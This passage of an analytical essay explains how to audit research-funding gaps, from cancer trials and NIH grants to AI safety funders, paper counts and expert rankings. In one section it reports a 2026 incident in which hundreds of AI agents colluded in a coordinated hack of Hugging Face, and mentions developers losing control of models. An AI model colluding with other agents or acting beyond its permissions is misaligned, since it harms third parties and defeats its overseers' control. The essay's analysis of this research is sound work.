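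This pattern alone doesn't establish the cause. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or dying patients might be willing to pay more. Leukaemias and lymphomas help test these explanations. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so a trial can be short even when patients live for many years. If scientific difficulty or weak demand were holding back research on patients with good survival, it should do so for blood cancers too. But blood cancer trials do not decline as survival improves, and if anything they increase.

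At low survival, blood cancers and other cancers have similar numbers of trials, which is evidence against the explanation that blood cancers are simply easier to study. If they were, they should have more trials at every level of survival, including among patients who die quickly, for whom the blood measures save little time. The test is unusually convincing for research on a gap because anyone defending that explanation would have to say why blood cancers are easier to study only when patients live long.

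Favouring short trials doesn't prove that companies run too few long ones, because society also benefits from getting results sooner, and a public-spirited funder would favour short trials to some extent. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. A 10-percentage-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. The private relationship is about 50% stronger than the public one. They report it as 35% stronger because they divide the difference by the private figure instead of the public one. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than twenty years and named a sponsor had public funding.

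This comparison is weaker than the one with blood cancers. The sponsor is unknown for about half of the trials, and public funders may have deliberately filled gaps that companies left, which would make them a poor guide to what an impartial funder would do. The history of prevention drugs supports the same conclusion, though. All six that American regulators had approved either relied on a quicker measure than survival or cancer cases, or came through publicly funded trials.

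A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, says its data contradict this explanation, because companies sponsor many trials on breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, where survival is good. But these cancers are also common, so they offer large markets. Budish and colleagues adjusted for market size and found a similar pattern when they compared stages of the same cancer, so the large number of trials on these cancers doesn't refute them.

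They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer trials. They value that loss at $89 billion, with a 95% interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. These figures measure the benefit of faster trials in general, and the part due to companies' short horizons is smaller.

### Applications and awards

A gap in a funder's portfolio can arise because few people applied or because the funder rejected those who did. The two possibilities combine exactly. With A for the applications on a question, T for all applications, O for the awards on the question, N for all awards and b for the benchmark's share,

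O / E = [A / (b × T)] × [(O / A) / (N / T)]

The first bracket is the supply factor, the number of applications divided by the number expected. The second is the selection factor, the question's success rate divided by the funder's overall success rate.

In the earlier example, a funder had 2,000 projects, 12 of them on a disease that should have 60. Suppose it received 10,000 applications, so its overall success rate was 20%. At the 3% benchmark, 300 applications would have concerned the disease, but only 120 did, and 10% of those succeeded. The supply factor is therefore 0.4 (120/300) and the selection factor is 0.5 (10%/20%). Their product, 0.2, is the ratio of actual to expected projects (12/60). If applications on the disease had succeeded at the overall rate, the funder would have supported 24 projects on it, still well short of 60.

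Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because funders keep rejected applications confidential. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, used NIH's rejected applications to study why black scientists get fewer grants than white ones. From 2000 to 2006, the success rate was 17.1% for black applicants and 29.3% for white applicants, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*. Hoppe and colleagues studied applications for NIH's standard research grant from 2011 to 2015. They found that black applicants were more likely to propose topics with low success rates, such as research on communities and whole populations, and that this accounted for over 20% of the funding gap.

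The important result for an auditor is that these topics had a selection factor below 1, but the reason is less clear. In *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants* (2019), Francis Collins, then NIH's director, suggested that reviewers might be biased against the topics or that the methods used to study them might need improvement. Scoring a proposal's importance and methods separately would help to tell these explanations apart, since weak methods should lower only the methods score.

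A reanalysis found a third reason. NIH consists of institutes with their own budgets and priorities, and *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, whose first author had also worked on the original study, describes its funding as 24 separate competitions. Reviewers gave the topics that black applicants favoured about the same scores as other topics. The topics did worse mainly because they went to institutes that fund a smaller share of their applications. The selection factor can therefore be split again:

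selection factor = (institute's success rate / NIH's success rate) × (topic's success rate / institute's success rate)

If NIH funds 20% of applications, one institute funds 12%, and a topic also succeeds 12% of the time within that institute, the topic's selection factor is 0.6 × 1. The 0.6 is the institute's funding rate relative to NIH's, and the 1 is the topic's success rate relative to the institute's. Training reviewers to be fairer would change nothing, because the gap comes from the institute's small budget. That doesn't make the gap harmless, since someone chose that budget. Sampat and colleagues found that institutes also differ in how closely their funding follows deaths and hospital admissions, so the same question might do better at one institute than at another.

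The supply and selection factors can affect each other. When an institute has a fixed budget for a topic, doubling the applications halves the success rate and leaves the number of awards unchanged. Encouraging more people to apply would therefore raise the supply factor, lower the selection factor and leave the gap the same.

Rejection can also reduce supply. *Strengthening and Sustaining Inter-Institutional Research Collaborations and Partnerships* advises research centres at minority-serving institutions to encourage junior scientists to study biological mechanisms alongside their work on health disparities, because this will make them more competitive. The advice is sensible for the scientists, but those who follow it have less time for the topics that NIH funds less often.

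In the example of 300 expected applications, the funder might accept applications on this subject half as often as others. If half of the researchers then decide that a 10% chance isn't worth the effort, 150 applications arrive and 15 succeed. The supply and selection factors are both 0.5, so half of the gap seems to come from the researchers, although the funder's choices caused all of it. In an extreme case, only people whose projects the funder likes still apply. They succeed at the normal rate, so the selection factor is 1 and the funder's records contain no sign of a problem.

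A funder can test whether expected rejection explains a low supply factor by announcing money reserved for the question. If expected rejection is the cause, researchers who abandoned proposals should apply in the first round. If hardly anyone applies, the field probably lacks trained people or a workable method. An auditor with no money to offer can ask researchers about the proposals they dropped and check whether applications fell in the years after success rates did.

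### When methods agree

Agreement between methods adds little evidence that a gap is real if the methods make the same errors. Suppose that 10% of the questions an auditor examines are real gaps, and that each of two methods flags 80% of the real gaps and 20% of the other questions. A question that one method flags has a 31% chance of being a real gap. If the methods err independently, a question that both flag has a 64% chance. If they always make the same errors, the chance remains 31%.

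The studies of gun research are partly independent. Alcorn's study and the one by Chien and colleagues had different funding and methods, but both counted publications, so changes in wording could have skewed both counts. Similarly, the shortfalls in gun funding and gun papers come from separate records, but both are measured against the death rate.

The table shows which errors can affect each method. Comparisons with disease burden and with users' demands share most of their errors, because both start from the same count of research. Researchers' own reports share the fewest errors with the other methods, so their agreement adds the most evidence. Application records are marked "sometimes" where the error depends on which benchmark the auditor uses for the supply factor.

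| Error | Disease burden | Users' demands | Text analysis | Researchers' reports | Application records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses reworded projects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company or secret research is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A broad category hides the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The benchmark ignores feasibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
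| Publicity exaggerates the need | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The people most affected do not take part | No | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Nobody has thought of the question | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a catalogue exists | Yes | Yes |

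## What the records of AI safety research and funding contain

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for this work. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, also from Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Governments pay through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own safety teams.

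AI safety research has no agreed boundary. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's research-tracking project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, explains that the observatory had to write its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier map from the same university, defines the field as research on unintended behaviour. Read literally, that definition leaves out deliberate misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes misuse, but only if the harm could be large-scale.

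### What the funders publish

Coefficient Giving publishes a list of its grants. A 2025 copy, from when it was still called Open Philanthropy, gives each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. A grant's full entry adds a short description. According to the description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab*, $200,000 was for developing AI standards and risk management frameworks. A reader can tell from this what the grant was for, but not why the funder preferred it to something else.

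The list also omits some of the largest grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small funder with an open grant platform, identifies three that were missing on 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) had already announced all three: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. They total at least $240 million. The lists for the two relevant funds showed $287 million for 2026, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed nearly half of the known money.

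The list leaves out declined proposals. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, but outsiders can't see which. According to Manifund, most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with the funder's own research rather than an application. This makes it hard to split a gap into a supply factor and a selection factor, because a researcher whom Coefficient Giving never approached has neither applied nor been turned down.

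The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reveals more about how its evaluators differ. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants and shows how much each of three groups of evaluators recommended for each recipient. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, the main group recommended $46,000 and a group focused on freedom recommended $1,561,000. An organisation's funding can evidently depend heavily on who reads its application. SFF gives no reasons for the differences, and three of the twelve evaluators are anonymous.

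SFF's list is of little use for counting research on a particular question, because it gives the purpose of every grant as "general support". METR, which tests what AI models can do, was to receive $548,000, but the list doesn't show which of its studies the money would pay for. SFF doesn't list rejected applications, but *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the amounts that evaluators recommended beyond what Tallinn paid for. This is a partial record of work that informed people wanted and the fund did not support.

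Entries can also disappear from the records. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation it had announced days earlier and removed it from the list, although it had already paid the recipient an earlier grant. Manifund also quotes the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds saying that some applications in the 2026 round went no further even though evaluators had recommended them. Those applications would be especially useful to an auditor because evaluators thought the work was worth funding and something else stopped it.

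The LTFF's database contains 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but Manifund found a chart in the fund's data that counts 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The database is therefore missing about 15% of the grants. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to explain more of its choices in quarterly reports, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The reports are meant to describe representative grants and why the fund made them, but to include private grants only in the totals. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November.

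*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a kind of selection that no such report would capture. One of the outgoing managers writes that many of the most exciting grants created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Over time, the manager began "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the charity's limits. Most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within those limits, but the others may never have been considered, let alone rejected.

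Several other funders publish much less. The table uses Manifund's findings as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it has made public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" | A list of the grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | A 2025 total for all its causes, and the number of organisations one AI fund supported | Amounts for each fund |
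| Astralis Foundation | A job advertisement that gives more than $60 million for 2026 so far | Any total on its own website |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Running totals, and the grants it makes through Manifund | Yearly figures and most individual grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | A directory of grant winners, and a total for 27 projects | A total for a second group of 21 projects |

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), a small funder of research on how AI agents interact, publishes fuller records, with the researcher, amount, dates and a description for each project. One entry is a $150,974 grant for Eugene Vinitsky at New York University to study how an agent can quickly learn the norms of a new team. An auditor could classify that grant by research question, which is impossible with a grant for general support. But the list is updated late, and in July 2025 it was missing four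 grants the foundation had already made that year.

The best information on unfunded proposals comes from small programmes. Proposals on Manifund's platform are public whether or not anyone funds them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round on a platform where reviewers can make their opinions public. The round funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%). Reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. An auditor who sorted all 581 applications by subject could calculate a supply factor and a selection factor, though only for a tiny part of the field's funding.

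Another small programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, supports research on AI systems that accept correction or shutdown. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. So if there is too little research on corrigibility, a shortage of willing people is not the obvious explanation, although the figures don't show how many applications were good.

Adding up applications across funders would count some proposals more than once. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share evaluators, imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the LTFF.

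### How much money there is

Manifund's digest is the most complete recent estimate of outside funding. The amounts in its table total about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%. When one funder provides this much of the money, its preferences can create a gap in the whole field, and there are few independent funders to compare it with.

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations), less than Manifund's figure of $409 million. Manifund's figure comes from two fund pages, one of which covers catastrophic risk more generally. Using the lower figure reduces the 2025 total to about $508 million. As of 1 November 2026, the latest defensible estimate for 2025 is therefore $510–570 million.

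The estimate leaves out companies' spending on their own safety teams, which may be large, most government money, and the 2025 grants of some private funders, such as about $7 million from the Future of Life Institute. It also counts some money twice, since one funder may give to another that then makes its own grants. Adding government programmes would create more double counting. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but its backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which are already in the table, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

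Much of the money doesn't pay for research. SFF's largest recommendation in 2025 was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts, and it also recommended $783,000 for a centre for AI journalism. An auditor who counted all the money as research funding would expect too much research on every question.

The funders' expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. This total is a forecast based partly on rough guesses. It also counts multi-year grants in full, including the two-year grant to Redwood Research and a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Even so, funding has increased. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so an audit of the 2025 portfolio may already be out of date.

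Few funders let researchers propose whatever they like. The six in Manifund's table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving invites proposals for certain purposes, such as training programmes and new organisations. But a researcher with an unusual question can often apply only to the smaller funders, and the larger funders may have no record of an idea that fits none of their plans.

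The widest source on individual grants is the database described in *Announcing Trace*. It started in August 2026 with $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, and by November it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders over nearly two decades. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, which may be inaccurate, and that the database includes guesses for funders that don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of an estimated $47 million, and the rest is recorded in lump sums. Lump sums have no subject, so an auditor should remove them before calculating each subject's share of the money.

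Funding totals also depend on when the data was collected. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for one fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks as it reclassified or redated grants. The LTFF's total for 2026 more than doubled in another two weeks when seven old grants appeared. A subject may look neglected in the latest few months only because nobody has yet updated the database.

### Maps of the papers

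Several groups have counted papers instead of grants. An early count by the Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up only 2% of AI research, as Semafor reported in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data to the end of 2023, found that safety research had grown fast, especially in 2023, but was still a small share of the total. Both counts use a very broad definition of safety.

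*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), the largest recent map, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026 (one had not yet held its 2026 conference). A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. The paper's definition of AI safety is narrower than the observatory's because it puts fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems in other classes.

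The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Four of them hold 73% of the papers: interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its output (657); alignment training (457); robustness to adversarial inputs (298); and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). The five smallest subjects have 27 papers between them:

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
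|---|---|
| Control: limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its users | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms: models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

These numbers probably understate the newer subjects. The map excludes preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which its compilers acknowledge contain a large part of safety research. Control has only nine papers, yet Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving credits with pioneering the subject, is getting more than $70 million. Each paper also gets only one label. A study that trains a deceptive model and then tests a way to catch it could be classified under model organisms, deception or monitoring. Model organisms has only five papers, so a few such choices could double its count or reduce it to zero.

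The map also shows that the philanthropic records cover little of the field. Its compilers searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders, and found a connection for 150 of 954 safety papers (16%) in 2026, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations with organisations, which would not change the result much. A question missing from every safety funder's grants might therefore still have plenty of papers by researchers those funders never supported.

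The number of papers credited to a company depends on the counting rule. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but had at least one author on 107, so counting only the papers it led would leave out more than half of its portfolio.

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. They added two approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but on which they found no company papers. Because companies may do research that they don't publish, they also considered companies' incentives to work on each approach. They singled out three as likely to remain neglected: model organisms, multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact) and safety by design, which includes systems with mathematical proofs of how they will behave.

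The gap in multi-agent safety research has since become less clear. The conference map has 45 papers on the subject, more than on eight of the others. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others in 2026 in offering up to $10 million for such research. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies would have little reason to support it, though funding outside researchers isn't the same as a company assigning its own staff to the work.

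*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares how often papers from AI companies and universities address risks that appear once people use a system. Only 4% of the company papers deal with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. According to the paper, business incentives increasingly shape companies' research priorities. But the university figure is only 6%, so companies' interests can't explain most of the shortage unless they also influence what academics study. Those interests more plausibly explain the lack of company research on bias, which the paper finds only academics now study. The conference map's count of safety papers could not show that gap, because the map treats ethics and fairness as a separate class.

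The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* groups papers by research agenda, meaning a programme of work with a common aim. On testing AI models, it lists 34 papers about capabilities in general, 13 about autonomy, 11 about a model's awareness of itself and its situation, and 6 about biological and chemical weapons.

The review also sorts the agendas by the problem they address, using a list that a researcher drew up in 2023. It places 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under corrigibility. Because the list predates the 2025 papers, it could reveal a problem that nobody was working on, but it represents one view of what the problems are. The counts also don't measure effort, because agendas differ greatly in size. The review estimates that one agenda, on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, occupies the equivalent of between 2 and 20 full-time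 people, and six agendas with 20 people each would be a larger effort than 24 with 2 each.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year, based on the work described on their websites. It counted 86% of the money as going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. These categories are too broad to show which questions within AI safety have no funding.

None of these maps calculates how much research to expect and compares its count with that number. The observatory and the conference map measure safety's share of all AI research, but not what that share should be. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measures safety's actual share of company research and explicitly separates it from the right share, which its author thinks is very high. Delaney and colleagues come closer to a benchmark by including approaches that have no papers and asking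 who has a reason to pursue them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* cites lawsuits as evidence that the neglected risks are already serious. Counting lawsuits by subject could supply a benchmark, but the paper does not use them to calculate how many papers to expect.

### One question under different headings

How much research an auditor finds on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon depends on which record they open and which heading they look under.

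| Record | Heading | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Biorisk | 3 papers |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Tests of dangerous capabilities | 55 papers, on dangers of all kinds |
| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | Tests related to weapons of mass destruction | 6 papers |
| SFF grants, 2025 | Biosecurity | About 7% of $34 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 to September | Biosecurity | More than $150 million |

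The small number of conference papers under the heading "biorisk" may understate how much the question has been studied, because a paper that tests a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses could be among the 55 on dangerous capabilities. Funding could be undercounted or overcounted, because Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants. An auditor who searched only the AI list could miss relevant work, while one who counted all $150 million would include pandemic research that has nothing to do with AI.

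If a benchmark predicted that 2% of the safety papers would address the question, we would expect about 47. Only 3 are under "biorisk", so the ratio of actual to expected papers would be 0.06, which looks like severe neglect. If all 55 papers on dangerous capabilities also counted, the ratio would be 1.2 and there would be no gap. Someone would have to read the abstracts of those 55 papers to find out how many count. They would also have to check the 199 papers on safeguards, which might include a method that makes a model refuse questions about pathogens. Reading all 254 abstracts would take about a day.

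## Auditing an AI safety funding portfolio

AI risk has no measure like the DALY that an auditor could use to calculate how many grants to expect on a question. The harms that worry safety researchers most haven't happened yet, so there are no deaths or years of illness to add up. The auditor can instead use incident records, expert rankings, or requests from regulators and the people AI affects.

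### Recorded incidents

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the database accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. An auditor could sort the incidents by research question and use each question's share as the benchmark. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) makes a related comparison, checking the security problems that AI companies invite outsiders to report against 1,130 incidents from the database and 359 academic papers.

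The number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look for them. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Some of that growth may come from public interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, while journalists may stop covering a kind of failure once it becomes routine. A question's share of the incidents can therefore change even if the harm stays the same.

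One editor's search can also change each incident type's share of the database. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns that its summary of three months in 2026 contains a cluster of reports from Kosovo, where manipulated media around an election had prompted an editor to search the local press for earlier cases. An auditor who relied on those three months would expect too much research on fake election videos.

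Some harms rarely appear in incident data. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the database's incidents, places only 2% of them before a system's release. Another view of the repository's data shows at most three incidents a year of social, economic and environmental harm combined. If a year has 300 incidents, that is 1%, so an auditor would expect only 4 of 400 grants to fund research on these harms.

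The definition of an incident explains part of this. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a second database, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, and harm that builds up slowly has no such event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot are probably undercounted. Every report came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account.

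A problem can cause many incidents without needing more research. Deepfake video is the most common purpose of the AI systems in the MIT data, so a benchmark based on incidents would predict a lot of research on it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature. It says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

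If a harm accounts for a large share of serious incidents, there is therefore good reason to ask whether research could prevent them. But a small share is a poor reason to expect little research on a harm, especially one that is slow, hidden or still in the future.

### Expert rankings

Experts can take account of harms that haven't happened yet. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on a scale from 1 to 5. An area's importance was how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Its tractability was how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The final score is

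promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest scores went to forecasting new abilities as models grow, testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction, testing models for deception, and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

This improves on disease burden in one respect, because the experts had to consider what extra money would achieve. But priorities also depend on the amount of money. Securing the supply chain for AI systems scored 4.57 for importance but only 3 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it needs a larger and longer programme. A funder with $100 million might reasonably rank it higher than one with $10 million would. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security firm Irregular, similarly separates the most important priorities, which tend to need governments or large institutions,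 from the most cost-effective ones, which are shared tools and procedures.

Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated only the areas they knew. The area with the highest score had three ratings for importance, all 5, and four for tractability. If one of those three importance ratings had been a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. Averages also hide disagreement. Twelve experts gave verifiable AI architectures an average importance of 3.92, but the variance was 2.63 on a five-point scale, so some must have rated the area very low.

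Like a list of patients' priorities, the experts' scores don't show how to divide a portfolio. If an auditor made each area's share proportional to its score, the highest-scoring of the 76 areas with enough ratings would get 2% of the grants and the lowest would get 0.4%, or about 8 and 2 grants in a portfolio of 400. The experts never said they wanted the grants divided so evenly.

The survey's omissions are a more serious problem. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance, so nobody rated research on how companies behave. The closest category was accountability, which included auditing and automated checks that companies comply with regulations, but the researchers dropped all four of its areas because too few people had rated them. An auditor who treated a missing score as zero would conclude that accountability needs no research.

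Experts may also depend on the funders under audit. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area. An unfunded area is unlikely to have such papers, or people to rate it. O'Brien and colleagues also name Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as a supporter of work in several high-scoring areas. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own subjects. A new survey could ask for each respondent's field and recent funders, so that the auditor could recalculate the ranking without the people each funder supports.

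The Singapore Consensus relies on discussion instead of scores. Its organisers circulated a draft to all conference participants and revised it to include points of broad agreement. This makes the result less dependent on three or four people, but it tends to remove ideas that only a minority supports. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the funder Jaan Tallinn. The document lists priorities but not the share of the money each should get. It also excludes research on AI policy, although it argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

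The expert sources share material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their initial list from a 2024 survey of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on the same survey and on research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If Anwar's team overlooked a question, the later lists could easily have overlooked it too.

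Expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security experts that closed before several incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of their models. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a member of the project says these incidents would surely have influenced the results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds research on it, helped support the survey, so an auditor should treat the survey as evidence from an interested party.

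### Regulators and the people affected

Regulators have to make decisions about AI and can often say exactly what they don't know, so an auditor can ask them which legal duties they can't enforce for lack of evidence or a reliable test. Their answers are likely to favour questions that existing laws cover. Regulators also learn mainly about problems that companies have to report, and *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that the legal reporting thresholds are high.

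People harmed by AI can describe problems that regulators and researchers miss. For chatbots, an auditor could follow the James Lind Alliance's procedure with teenagers, parents and doctors. The procedure works less well for a future catastrophe, since nobody knows who the victims would be. A random sample of the public could stand in for them after hearing from experts who disagree. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend public surveys or workshops to add the values that a survey of technical experts leaves out.

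Each benchmark has a different weakness, so the auditor should choose one before counting the grants and also show the results for the others. The auditor should use the views of today's users for questions about harm to them, and the views of experts, including some from outside the field, for questions about future AI systems.

### Whether thin categories gave a warning

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. The hack allows a rough check on whether gaps in earlier maps of research pointed to a real danger.

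Earlier research mapping and expert rankings gave some warning of the incident. Of the eleven categories on the 2024 map by Delaney and colleagues, only multi-agent safety and control had no company papers, and both fit the incident well. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues, who answered by March 2025, ranked four areas of multi-agent research 7th, 8th, 11th and 17th, the last being detecting and preventing collusion between AI systems. Incident records gave much less warning, because nearly all incidents in the MIT data up to 2025 that involved failures of the AI itself came from a lack of ability or robustness.

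But one incident is a weak test. Seven of the eleven categories had three papers or fewer, so an incident that fell into a category at random would probably have fallen into one of those seven. Anyone who already knows what happened can also choose the category that fits best. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledge that their count of zero understates the work on multi-agent safety. Their search missed relevant research by Google DeepMind, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords.

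The map and the survey aren't independent either, because the same think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, produced both, and both drew on Anwar's list. The incident also doesn't show that more research would have prevented it. A fairer test would begin with a published list of thin categories. People who hadn't seen the list would assign each later incident to a category, and the auditor would check whether serious incidents fell into the thin categories more often than the number of those categories alone would predict.

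### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has made 400 grants from 1,000 applications. An auditor wants to know if the funder neglects research on whether AI developers keep their safety commitments, such as a promise to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A grant counts if it funds research that compares what a developer did with what it had promised. Grants to write better commitments or develop new tests don't count. The auditor sets these rules before reading any of the grants.

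For the benchmark, 60 people from regulators, consumer groups and organisations that use AI divide 100 points among a list of research questions. They give this one an average of 8 points, so the auditor expects 8% of the grants, or 32, to address it. Two readers go through all 400 grants and find 4. The funder also lets the auditor see the rejected applications:

| | Expected | Found | Found / expected |
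|---|---|---|---|
| Applications on the question | 80 | 30 | 0.375 (supply factor) |
| Success rate | 40% | 13.3% | 0.333 (selection factor) |
| Grants on the question | 32 | 4 | 0.125 |

The two factors multiply to 0.125. If the 30 applications had succeeded at the usual rate of 40%, the funder would have made 12 grants on the question, still 20 short. Encouraging more applications without changing the success rate would also fall short, since 80 applications would produce only about 11 grants.

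The low success rate is unlikely to be due to bad luck. If each application had a 40% chance of success, the probability of 4 or fewer successes out of 30 would be about 0.15%. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 31%, so the selection factor could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

**Other benchmarks.** Suppose a new survey of experts gives the question 3%, and 1% of recorded incidents involve a broken safety commitment. The results change as follows:

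| Benchmark | Share | Expected grants | Supply factor | Selection factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and users | 8% | 32 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Experts | 3% | 12 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Incidents | 1% | 4 | 3 | 0.333 | 1 |

The gap disappears under the incident benchmark. That benchmark is hard to defend here, because a company can break a promise to test a model without causing an incident, and outsiders may never find out. The expert benchmark is more plausible, and the number of applications is exactly as expected under it.

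The selection factor is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the benchmark. Someone who rejects all three benchmarks still has to explain why applications on this question succeed a third as often as average. Data on rejected applications is therefore especially valuable in a field with no agreed measure of need.
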